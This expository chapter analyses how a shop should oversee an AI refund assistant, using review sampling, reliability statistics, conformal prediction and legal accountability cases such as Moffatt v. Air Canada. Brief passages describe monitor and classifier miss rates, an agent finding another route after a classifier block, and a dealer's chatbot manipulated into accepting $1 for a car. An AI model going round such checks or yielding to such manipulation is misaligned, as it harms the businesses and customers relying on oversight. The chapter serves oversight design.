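### What two reviewers can catch

If the shop's two reviewers choose their 1,500 spare checks at random from the assistant's 9,500 decisions, they will come across about 30 of the 190 errors:

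190 × 1,500 / 9,500 = 30

Suppose each reviewer catches 80% of the errors in the work they check. The two reviewers will then catch 24 errors a month and leave the other 166 uncorrected. Even if the shop delayed payment until after the check, catching those 24 at $50 each would save $1,200 of the $9,500 that errors cost each month.

The shop should not assume the 80% is right, because few of Anthropic's testers noticed a dangerous command. It can measure the figure by mixing in requests whose correct answers it already knows. If reviewers correct 40 of 50 planted errors, the 80% has some support.

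The sample is more useful for measuring errors than for stopping them. Finding 24 errors in 1,500 decisions gives a rate of 1.6%, and dividing by 0.8 to allow for the errors reviewers miss gives 2%. The count would usually vary by chance between about 14 and 34, or an error rate of 1.2% to 2.8%. If the assistant's error rate doubled, the reviewers would expect to find 48 errors, which would give the shop good reason to investigate.

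Spread over a 30-day month, the sample is 50 decisions a day. At the usual error rate, the reviewers find two or three errors every three days. If a supplier's update raised the rate to 10%, they would find about 12 in the same period, and the shop could stop payments within days.

Reviewers can catch more errors if they know where to look. In April, the assistant made 60 errors on 600 furniture claims and 178 on everything else. A random sample would have caught about 30 errors, while checking every furniture claim and using the remaining 900 checks on other requests would have caught about 62. The shop would then have to calculate error rates for furniture and other goods separately, because a sample weighted towards furniture would overstate the assistant's overall error rate.

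### When a check pays

Reviewers also make mistakes of their own. They may overturn a correct decision, perhaps by refusing an honest customer whom the assistant would have paid. A check on one decision pays for itself when

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × M

Here p is the chance that the decision is wrong, d is the share of wrong decisions that the check catches, and L is the loss avoided each time it catches one. The cost of the check is c, f is the share of correct decisions it wrongly overturns, and M is the loss from each such mistake.

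Suppose the reviewers also wrongly overturn 1% of correct decisions, and each of these mistakes costs the same $50. The sample of 1,500 contains 1,470 correct decisions, so the reviewers remove 24 errors and add about 15. If they overturned more than about 1.6% of correct decisions, they would add more errors than they removed, and the shop would be better off without the checks even if the reviews were free.

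They do not, of course. If each check takes $3 of a reviewer's time, the figures per decision are as follows.

| | Clothing and household goods | Furniture |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the decision is wrong | 2% | 10% |
| Loss avoided | $0.80 | $4.00 |
| Reviewer's time | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| New mistakes | $0.49 | $0.45 |
| Net result | −$2.69 | +$0.55 |

On these assumptions, a check stops enough errors to pay for itself only where the assistant is wrong more than about 8.6% of the time. Random checks on clothing can still be worth making because they help the shop estimate the error rate, a benefit the formula leaves out, but the shop may not need 1,500 of them.

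An automatic check can be worthwhile at much lower error rates because c is small. M can also be small. When Claude Code's classifier blocks a harmless command, the assistant receives the reason and usually finds another way, so the mistake adds one retry. But if a classifier in the shop turned an approval into a refusal, an honest customer would go without a refund.

The shop could avoid that by using the classifier only to flag decisions for a reviewer. Suppose it flags 80% of the wrong decisions and 10% of the correct ones. Each month the reviewers would receive 152 wrong decisions and 931 correct ones, a total of 1,083, which is within the 1,500 they have time for. About 14% of the flagged decisions would be wrong, enough to make each check worthwhile. Reviewers who spot 80% of the errors would catch about 122, compared with 24 from the random sample. They would also have time for 417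 random checks.

Reviewers who handle only flagged cases will also clear some that deserved the flag. Anthropic's classifier similarly has a quick first stage that flags commands and a slower second stage that reconsiders them. In the March evaluation, the second stage cut false blocks from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised missed dangers from 6.6% to 17%. The shop's figure of 122 also depends on the classifier flagging 80% of the errors. The classifier would flag fewer if the same false stories tended to mislead both it and the assistant.

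## Predictability: how much evidence a role needs

Suppose two refund assistants each get 190 of 9,500 decisions wrong. One makes nearly all its mistakes on claims for parcels that the courier recorded as delivered, so the shop can remove most of the errors by sending those claims to a reviewer. The other's mistakes could occur on any claim, so reviewers don't know which ones to check.

The two assistants are equally accurate, but one is more predictable. Predictability is how well people can know a component's behaviour before they use it, including the kind and size of its errors. A component can be predictable without being accurate. For example, a program that approved every claim up to $200 would pay all the false ones but never refuse an honest customer. The shop could estimate the cost from the number of false claims it usually receives.

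Predictability also differs from determinism, which means that the same input always produces the same output. A deterministic model might approve "my kettle arrived cracked" and refuse "the kettle was cracked when it came", and the shop would not find out until a customer wrote the second version. A fair die is not deterministic, but we can predict how often it will land on six.

Being able to explain each decision does not make a component predictable either. The shop could replace its model with a rule that refunds a missing parcel if the courier lists it as lost. Everyone could explain the rule's decisions, but nobody could predict how many bad refunds it would pay without knowing how often the courier's records are wrong. Conversely, a doctor may be unable to say why one of the retinal models described earlier flagged a particular photograph, even though the model's error rate on the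 familiar cameras is well established.

### One model, several reliabilities

Reliability is the measured rate at which a component does its job correctly under stated conditions, so it can't be measured until someone specifies the job. Samani and Atkeson illustrate this with *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023), in which GPT-4 worked in several arrangements on 100 block puzzles, known as Blocksworld.

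| Arrangement | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 plans, one attempt | 40 of 100 plans valid |
| GPT-4 judges plans | Accepts 38 of 45 invalid plans, rejects 1 of 55 valid ones |
| GPT-4 plans and revises until GPT-4 as judge accepts | 55 of 100 final plans valid |
| GPT-4 plans and revises until a conventional validator accepts | 88 of 100 final plans valid |

GPT-4 has long been superseded, so the figures matter now only as an illustration of the method. The 40 measures the model as a planner, while the 88 measures the planner and validator working together. A team that kept only the final plans would credit the model with the validator's work. Samani and Atkeson therefore advise recording each component's contribution before any other component acts on it. A judge needs separate figures for accepting bad plans and rejecting good ones, because the two errors have different consequences.

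A sample can also mislead. The judge's 38 of 45 probably overstates how often it would accept an invalid plan that it saw for the first time, because Valmeekam and colleagues counted its verdicts only on final plans. The process stopped as soon as the judge accepted a plan. When the judge correctly rejected an invalid plan, GPT-4 revised the plan and the rejection was not counted, unless the 15 permitted rounds had run out.

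In a follow-up, *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024), the judge accepted 64 of 345 invalid plans, or 19%. (This percentage is approximate because the counts do not match the overall accuracy reported beside them.) On Mystery Blocksworld, the same puzzle with the names of objects and actions disguised, it accepted only 2 of 397 invalid plans but rejected 100 of 103 valid ones. The change of wording was enough to make a lenient judge reject almost every plan, even though its role and the logic of the task had stayed the same.

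Similarly, the refund assistant's 2% applies to deciding ordinary refund requests and is no evidence of how well the same model would check another model's decisions or draft the shop's refund rules.

### Errors over many steps

If a component gets each step wrong with probability p, and errors are independent, the chance that it completes n steps without an error is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If each step is right 99% of the time, the chance that every step is right is 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90 for ten steps and 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 for a hundred. The shop's workflow uses the model for one step. If a ten-step agent with 99% reliability per step replaced it, about 10% of cases would contain an error, up from 2% now. To get back to 2%, each step would have to be right about 99.8% of the time.

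The formula assumes that any error spoils the case and that errors are independent, but neither is always true. An agent that notices a failed search and repeats it will do better than the formula predicts. Errors also cluster on hard cases. With an independent 40% chance of success on each attempt at a blocks problem, GPT-4 would have solved 99.95% of the problems (1 − 0.6¹⁵) in 15 attempts with a perfect validator. It actually solved 88%, because it kept failing on some of them. Clustering makes retries less useful, but it also makes long tasks somewhat safer than the formula suggests, because the errors fall in fewer tasks.

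### What a clean test proves

The shop expects ordinary mistakes, but some failures should hardly ever happen, such as approving a false claim because the customer threatened to sue. Suppose it tests the assistant on n messages of this kind and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

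p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, if a component has no failures in n trials, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 300 trials without a failure, that bound is about 1%. A single failure in n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

Someone also has to determine the right answer to each test message. The table assumes that the two reviewers use all 1,500 of their spare checks each month for this.

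| Failure rate the shop wants to rule out | Clean trials needed | Reviewers' time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 6 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 2 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 20 months |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 167 years |

The rule holds only if the test messages are a random sample of those the assistant will receive. Leong's 1,350 failure-free trials of the file-deletion check would put its failure rate below about 0.2%, but they were not a random sample of real attacks.

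In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a typical requirement for such software, that the chance of failure during a ten-hour mission be no more than one in a billion. Software that just met it would fail about once in 10 billion hours. Testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, for the first failure, and with 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years. Fixing bugs and extrapolating from the improvement would also take too long. For one program, Butler and Finelli calculated that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs before the trend reached the target, and that the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

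Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. Software that receives one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to test on each could meet the same requirement after about 1.3 years of testing. The refund assistant seems to fit this exception, because it receives about 317 requests a day and a computer could run through years of them in far less time. But Butler and Finelli also point out that checking whether an answer is right often takes longer than producing it, and the shop has this problem.

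Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* finds that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be scientifically justified. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level, but acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is difficult to demonstrate that way. A shop that needs a failure to be rarer than its tests can show has to prevent it with an enforced limit or leave the task out of the role.

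### How far reliability trails capability

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task can be before models start to fail at it. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR determines how long skilled people need for more than a hundred software tasks, runs each model six times on every task, and fits a curve that predicts the model's success from the human time. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and its 80% horizon is defined the same way. Both refer to how long a person would take, and the model usually works several times faster.

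The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 8 hours, and assume for illustration that its odds of success halve whenever the task doubles in length. Its odds are even at 8 hours, 2 to 1 at 4 hours and 4 to 1 (80%) at 2 hours, so its 80% horizon is 2 hours. For odds of 99 to 1 (99%), the task must take a person less than 5 minutes.

METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons, which have grown at similar rates. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that there are no data at 95% or 99% to show this. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analyses data on 228 tasks and 26 models and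 finds that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A horizon in that range would be hard to estimate precisely, since a slight change in a model's success rate could move it by many minutes.

Because the 50% and 80% horizons grow at similar rates, reliability on these tasks trails capability by a roughly constant delay. If the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon and both double every four months, then in eight months models will succeed 80% of the time at tasks on which they now succeed half the time. Whether that carries over to ordinary work is disputed. METR's tasks are self-contained and scored by a program, and METR found that success drops substantially when people judge the whole result. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's admission that very few of the tasks punish mistakes, whereas a refund paid to the wrong person is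 lost. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from OpenAI's data that the 80% horizon on the company's real internal work grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

The longest time horizons are also the least certain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR published new measurements in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the capabilities relevant to AI R&D as getting harder to measure. The update added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models designed new evaluations for METR, and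 METR's staff considered none of them useful.

A 50% horizon also doesn't show how the failures are distributed. On tasks near GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user could learn not to give it the tasks it always fails, but one success on a mixed task is weak evidence that it will succeed the next time.

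Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, studied this kind of inconsistency directly. They gave 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, the same tasks five times each. One set was GAIA, 165 tasks for a general assistant that involve browsing and handling files. The other was a simulated airline's customer service, where agents change bookings and issue refunds. They scored each task's consistency as

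(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes or five failures both score 1, four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04.

Consistency was low for every model, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. Models were inconsistent even when the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, was set to zero, as it was wherever the model allowed it. Valmeekam and colleagues had assumed that a temperature of zero made GPT-4 deterministic. Rabanser and colleagues attribute the remaining variation to causes such as rounding errors and the load on the supplier's servers. Merely rewording the instructions also made many models do worse, although most coped well with simulated technical faults.

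Over 24 months, Rabanser and colleagues' combined measure of reliability improved moderately on customer service and barely at all on GAIA, even though accuracy rose considerably. They treat reliability as independent of accuracy, but their consistency score partly depends on it. A component that is right 98% of the time on average cannot score below about 0.92. Low consistency is therefore mostly a problem for agents that still fail often, and the refund assistant would do well on this measure. The customer-service results cover only 26 tasks, because the researchers dropped 24 that contained errors, and the models they tested already have successors.

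The researchers' results on confidence matter more for the shop. They use "predictability" narrowly, to mean whether an agent's stated confidence shows when it is likely to fail. Recent models are better calibrated. But an assistant that claimed 98% confidence in every refund decision, and was right on 98% of them, would be perfectly calibrated and no help in choosing which ones to review. To help, it would have to be more confident in the decisions it gets right than in those it gets wrong. Models have generally improved at this on customer service, but not noticeably on GAIA.

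*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes that testers set a minimum result for each measure before testing begins and never merge the measures into one score. For example, the shop could require the assistant to give the same decision on reworded requests in at least 98% of cases. Setting the minimum beforehand stops a manager who is keen to launch from deciding afterwards that 94% is enough.

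### What spoils an estimate

Even a careful measurement can go wrong once the system is in use, and Samani and Atkeson list several causes. A deployed system produces outcome data only for the contributions it uses or checks. Some honest customers complain when the shop refuses their claims, but nobody reports that it has paid a false one. If the shop stopped checking because the assistant seemed reliable, it would not notice when the assistant got worse.

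Random checks fix this if the shop knows how likely it was to check each decision. Suppose in April it checks all 600 furniture claims and a random 900 of the other 8,900, and spots every error in those 1,500. It would expect to find 60 errors on furniture and 18 elsewhere. Dividing 78 errors by 1,500 checks gives 5.2%, which is far too high. Each of the 18 errors stands for 8,900/900, or about 9.9, decisions, so the 18 count as 178. That makes 238 errors in 9,500 decisions, or 2.5%, which is the true rate.

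An estimate also goes out of date when the inputs or the model change, and if both change, it can be hard to tell which one affected performance. When researchers moved a system of language-model agents from one 3D printer to another, the agents' documentation changed too. Similarly, a shop that changed its supplier's model and its returns policy in the same week would have trouble explaining a rise in errors. It could record what changed and measure again, or give older results less weight so that the estimate also reflects unannounced changes.

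A model used to check another will miss the errors that both make. If two models each get 2% of refund decisions wrong independently, both will be wrong on 0.04% of them, or about 4 a month. If half of each model's errors are shared, both will be wrong on at least 1%, or 95 a month. Conventional software has the same weakness. Butler and Finelli recount an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who had 27 versions of a program written separately and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

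Butler and Finelli also show that observing no shared failures proves little. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. Even if the true rate were a thousand times higher, a century of testing would probably not reveal it. For the shop, the practical course is to run both models on the same requests, compare each with the reviewers' answers rather than just with each other, and count the requests that both get wrong.

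Finally, an average can hide rare, large errors. Suppose a rival assistant makes only 140 errors a month at $50 each, costing $7,000. But about once every ten months, a gang finds a story that the assistant always believes and uses it to take $25,000 over two days. This adds an average of $2,500 a month, bringing the total to $9,500, the same as for the present assistant. A three-month trial would have a 73% chance of missing the fraud and making the rival look $2,500 a month cheaper. Because an average can hide such errors, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety violations out of their overall score. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations they counted in customer service.

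### Deciding when to ask a person

A component that is wrong too often for a role may still be usable if it hands over the right cases. KnowNo, the robot planner mentioned earlier, does this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's scores into a set of answers with a known chance of including the correct one. Ren, Dixit and colleagues designed KnowNo for ambiguous instructions, such as "place the bowl in the microwave" when the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one (*Robots That Ask For Help*, 2023).

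The language model writes four possible actions, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is correct, and the probability it assigns to each letter becomes that option's score. The scores need not be accurate, because the examples used to set the threshold correct for errors in the scores.

For the shop's choice between "approve" and "refuse", suppose the correct decision has to be in the set 99% of the time.

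1. The reviewers establish the correct decision for 499 past requests chosen at random.
2. The model scores both decisions for each request, and the shop records the score of the correct one.
3. The shop sorts these 499 scores and takes the fifth-lowest, say 0.30, as the threshold.
4. For a new request, the program keeps every decision that scores at least 0.30. If one remains, the system carries it out. If both remain, a reviewer decides.

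A request that scores 0.85 for "approve" and 0.15 for "refuse" leads to a payment, while one that scores 0.62 and 0.38 goes to a reviewer. The 99% comes from ranking the scores of the correct decisions. If the new request comes from the same source as the 499, the score of its correct decision is equally likely to have any of the 500 ranks. It falls below the threshold only if it is one of the lowest five, which has a probability of 5/500, or 1%.

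In a test with a robot arm sorting toy food, Ren and colleagues set a target success rate of 75%. The robot completed 74% of trials, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. It asked at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. To keep errors from compounding over the several steps of each trial, they calibrated on whole sequences, using the lowest score that a correct action received at any step.

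The guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the examples, so it would not extend to furniture if none of the shop's 499 requests concerned furniture. A gang that learned which stories score well would deliberately break this assumption. Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only to the average over all requests. With furniture properly represented among the examples, a shop could reach a 95% target while being right on only 55% of furniture claims, if it was right on 97.7% of other claims.

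KnowNo also assumes the human helper chooses correctly, the text given to the model describes the objects accurately, and the robot can carry out the action. In a kitchen test with a target of 85%, it chose a correct plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks. The shop's reviewers also make mistakes, so fewer than 99% of its final decisions would be right.

The method fixes the error rate and lets the number of requests for help vary. When Ren and colleagues tried GPT-3.5 on the kitchen scenarios without running the robot, its plans still met the target, but it asked for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for their main model. A robot's owner may put up with the extra questions, but the shop's reviewers have time for only 1,500 requests a month. If a new model raised the share it referred from 10% to 20%, they would receive 1,900, and the shop would have to hire another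 reviewer or accept more errors.

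## Accountability: who answers for what the component does

Suppose the refund assistant denies a refund to a customer whose $85 jacket never arrived. The model can't repay the customer with its own money or be fired, so a person or company has to answer for the refusal. Accountability means a named party must explain what the system did, bear the consequences and correct any mistake.

Accountability has four parts. The customer needs a named party to turn to. That party needs a record from which it can reconstruct the decision, because otherwise the shop can apologise but can't find out what happened. The party must also have a duty to explain the decision to whoever is entitled to ask. Finally, there must be a route to redress, or the customer may get a full explanation without recovering the $85.

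*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations that found 113 different conceptions of accountability. Most conceptions involve a relationship between someone who gives an account and someone with the right to demand it. The first reports what happened. The second questions the report, reaches a judgement and may require a remedy. In the jacket case, the shop could pay the $85, compensate the customer for any further loss, penalise whoever was at fault, or change the system so that the error does not recur.

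*LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies of language-model applications, describes deployments as routinely lacking a named accountable party, a traceable record and a way to correct errors. It also finds that researchers have argued for most accountability mechanisms without measuring how well they work.

### Cause, liability and transparency

Causal responsibility concerns who or what caused an event. Cranefield and Oren repeat an example from the political scientist Melvin Dubnick, in which two people meet and later marry because a third left the bus seat between them empty. The third person helped cause the marriage, but nobody would ask them to account for it. In the shop's case, a courier who left the jacket at the wrong house helped cause the customer's loss, but the shop owes the customer the explanation because it sold them the jacket.

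Legal liability is a duty to pay or to suffer a penalty under the law. The shop could meet this duty by settling a claim for $85 without finding out why the assistant refused it. It could also explain and correct a mistake that no court would have made it pay for.

Transparency means making information available. If the shop published its 2% error rate every month, it would be more transparent, but that wouldn't help the customer get a refund. The political scientist Jonathan Fox, whose work Cranefield and Oren summarise, calls accountability soft when outsiders can demand answers and hard when someone can also impose a penalty or require compensation.

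### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines can leave nobody responsible for what they do.

1. People are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they know enough about how it will behave and can control it.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody meets this condition. The operator answers for using it as the manual describes, and the manufacturer answers if it does not work as the manual describes.
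3. A learning machine follows rules that it acquired from data or experience, and it may go on changing them in use. No programmer wrote those rules.
4. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can therefore predict or control its behaviour well enough to meet the condition in step 1.
5. It would be unjust to hold either of them responsible, and the machine cannot take their place.

Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up such machines, so he expected society to face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility could not close.

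The refund model does not learn in use, because its parameters stay fixed until the supplier replaces it. That weakens step 3 only a little, since nobody can read the model's rules in advance either. Step 1 is easier to dispute, because the shop knows that about 190 decisions a month will be wrong, even though it cannot predict which ones. It chose to let the assistant decide because this saves reviewers' time. Someone who knowingly takes a risk for their own benefit, and places part of it on others, can fairly be asked to answer for the result. Employers already answer for a delivery driver's careless driving at work, although they do not control the vehicle themselves.

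This reply justifies making the shop explain and pay for the assistant's errors, but it does less to justify blaming the shop. If the shop let the assistant decide furniture claims without testing it on any, the shop was careless and deserves blame for the errors. If the shop tested the assistant thoroughly and it then failed in a way that the tests gave no sign of, the shop should still repay the customer, but nobody may have done anything wrong. So there can be a gap in blame even when the shop is accountable.

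The customer never agreed to the 2% error rate, so the shop can't answer a complaint by pointing out that it expected some errors.

### The moral crumple zone

When a company has not decided who will answer for a system, the blame may fall on whoever was nearest to it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, a human operator with little control over an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the technology and the company that built it.

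One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let coolant escape. Its control-room light had gone out, so the operators believed the valve had closed, but the light showed only whether the valve had been signalled to open. Much of the early blame fell on the operators.

Responsibility for the fatal 2018 collision in Tempe is less clear-cut. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber, which was testing the car, was not criminally liable. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but they also faulted Uber for failing to supervise its drivers properly.

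The shop could create a crumple zone by making its two reviewers sign off on all 10,000 requests a month. Every wrong refusal would then have a human approval on record, even though the reviewers have time to check only a fifth of the requests.

Cranefield and Oren describe a principle from research on systems of interacting software agents that would help here. An agent is accountable only for goals it has explicitly accepted, and it may first state what resources it needs to achieve them. A reviewer could likewise agree to do at most 1,000 checks a month, and a manager who assigned more would answer for the extra checks.

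### What an assistant seems entitled to promise

A representative's actual authority is what the employer has permitted. Apparent authority is what an outsider can reasonably believe the representative may do, based on something the employer has said or done. Suppose a shop puts an employee behind the till and privately tells her never to give discounts. If she offers a customer 10% off and the customer accepts, the shop may have to honour it, because the customer had no way of knowing about the instruction.

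Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues, lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton, advise companies to distinguish an AI agent's access to a system from its actual authority. Apparent authority can be wider than both. Suppose the refund assistant wrote its own replies and told a customer, "Your $350 refund is approved." The role statement forbids this, and the payment software would reject the payment, but that software doesn't limit what the assistant can promise. Because the message appeared in the shop's own chat window, the customer may reasonably have believed it.

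A program might not count as an agent in law. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, treats a program as an instrument of whoever uses it. A court could therefore treat the message as the shop's own statement and reach much the same result.

In either case, it matters whether the customer's belief was reasonable. In December 2023, a man instructed a California Chevrolet dealer's chatbot to agree with anything he said, then got it to accept $1 for a new car. He could hardly have argued that he believed the offer. The shop can also influence what customers reasonably believe. A notice beside the message box saying that staff decide all refunds above $200 would make it harder for a customer to justify relying on a promised $350 refund. The same notice would help the shop much less if it were deep in the terms and conditions.

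### Moffatt v. Air Canada

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for flights from Vancouver to Toronto. According to the chatbot's reply, a traveller could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. But the reply linked to a page on which the airline ruled out the reduced fare for completed trips. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, and Air Canada refused the application.

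An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline would update it. The airline still declined to pay the difference, so Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online.

The tribunal decided the case in February 2024 on negligent misrepresentation, not apparent authority or breach of contract. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care and had carelessly made a misleading statement, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. The tribunal found that Air Canada owed the duty because Moffatt was its customer, and that it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It found Moffatt's reliance reasonable because a customer has no reason to know that one part of a website is accurate and another is not.

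Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

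The legal ground limits what other companies can conclude. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might defend itself against a negligence claim by showing that it took reasonable care. That defence would not work if a court found that the chatbot's promise bound the company through apparent authority. The tribunal's decisions also do not bind other courts, even in British Columbia.

Air Canada had explained the error and promised to prevent another well before the tribunal ruled, but Moffatt waited about 15 months for redress. Moffatt also supplied the record of the conversation, a screenshot. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked.

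### What British regulators expect

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates banks, insurers and other financial firms, says on its website that it does not plan extra regulations for AI and will rely on existing frameworks. On 19 October 2026 it published examples of good and poor practice, including 20 short case studies. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) notes that the examples create no new requirements.

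The poor examples include firms that deployed AI tools before deciding who governed them. According to the National Law Review, staff at these firms had no clear way to raise problems or challenge decisions when risks emerged, and adding governance afterwards left gaps in accountability. Other firms accepted suppliers' assurances without testing them, although a firm remains accountable for AI services it outsources. *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (The Paypers, 2026) describes a good example, in which a firm set up an independent ethics panel to review proposed uses before deployment.

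The FCA considers it good practice for senior managers to own the risks of AI in their business areas from the design stage. As Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) explains, they need not be experts in every technical detail, but they must understand AI well enough to challenge how their staff use it. The FCA also warns firms against relying too heavily on people to step in. If people repeatedly have to prevent bad outcomes, the firm should consider changing the model or its use.

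In its 24 November statement on AI agents, the FCA said that firms and their senior managers remain responsible for an agent, whether they build it or buy it. Infosecurity Magazine reports that managers must take "reasonable steps" to understand the risks, and that the FCA can fine firms, ban individuals from regulated work, censure firms publicly or prosecute. CNA reports that a company can't avoid regulation by calling itself a technology provider if its agent offers regulated services.

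Firms must prepare for customers' agents as well as their own. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* lists what a firm should work out: whether it is dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. The firm then has to judge authority that someone else granted. The refund shop could soon face this problem, since Meta says its personal agent, Muse, can chase refunds. The shop accepts requests only from the customer who placed the order, so it would have to decide whether that customer's agent qualifies.

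Few financial firms yet give their own agents a role like the refund assistant's. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), which presents a survey run with the FCA, reports that 86% of 196 firms used AI. Most of the detailed findings rest on the 105 firms that completed the full survey, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out, and only 2%, or about two firms, reported agents with broad autonomy. Even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10% expected agents to approve customer outcomes or initiate payments, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). The results describe only the participating firms.

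The survey also suggests that many firms would struggle to explain the decisions of systems they buy. While 77% relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built themselves, only 24% did so for systems from outside suppliers.

The FCA does not regulate an ordinary shop's refunds, but consumer law applies to them. Under guidance that the UK's Competition and Markets Authority updated on 30 October, businesses should test their agents, fix problems promptly, and tell customers they are dealing with AI where this could affect their decisions. Legal 500 adds that a business remains responsible for what its agent does even if it uses an outside supplier.

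### Provider and deployer under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act divides duties for high-risk systems between the provider, which develops the system or puts its name on it, and the deployer, which uses it. The table lists the main duties.

| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Manages risks, writes the technical documentation and has the system's conformity assessed | For some uses, including credit scoring, assesses the effects on fundamental rights |
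| Supervision | Designs the system so that people can oversee it | Assigns people with the competence, training and authority to do so |
| Records | Builds in automatic logging | Keeps the logs under its control for at least six months |
| Faults | Corrects them and reports serious incidents to the authorities | Stops using the system if it presents a risk, and informs the provider |
| Explanation | Gives deployers instructions for use | Tells people that the system is involved in decisions about them and, in many cases, explains its part on request |

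Like the supervision rules described earlier, these duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these dates from 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, respectively.

These duties would apply to the shop only if it gave the assistant a high-risk use, such as instalment decisions. Even then, a customer could complain to a supervisory authority about a breach but would have no right to compensation under the Act. Compensation would have to come from other law or the shop's own policy.

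### One wrong refusal, from log to repayment

The customer with the missing jacket writes on 14 March, and the assistant refuses the refund because the order record lists the parcel as delivered. The shop's log entry might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | No. 20417, received 14 March, 10:42 |
| Order | Jacket, $85, bought 5 March; no earlier refund |
| Message, stored in full | "My jacket never came. The courier's photo shows a blue door and mine is green." |
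| Data given to the model | Copy of the order record at 10:42, with the status "delivered 11 March"; no photograph |
| Checks by ordinary code | Product, date, language and customer's account all within the operating conditions |
| Versions | Supplier's model 4.2, prompt 17, role statement 3 |
| Output | "Refuse" |
| Human review before the decision took effect | None |
| Sent to the customer | Notice of refusal, with a link for asking a reviewer to reconsider |
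| Later events | Complaint 15 March; reviewer reversed the decision and paid $85 on 16 March |

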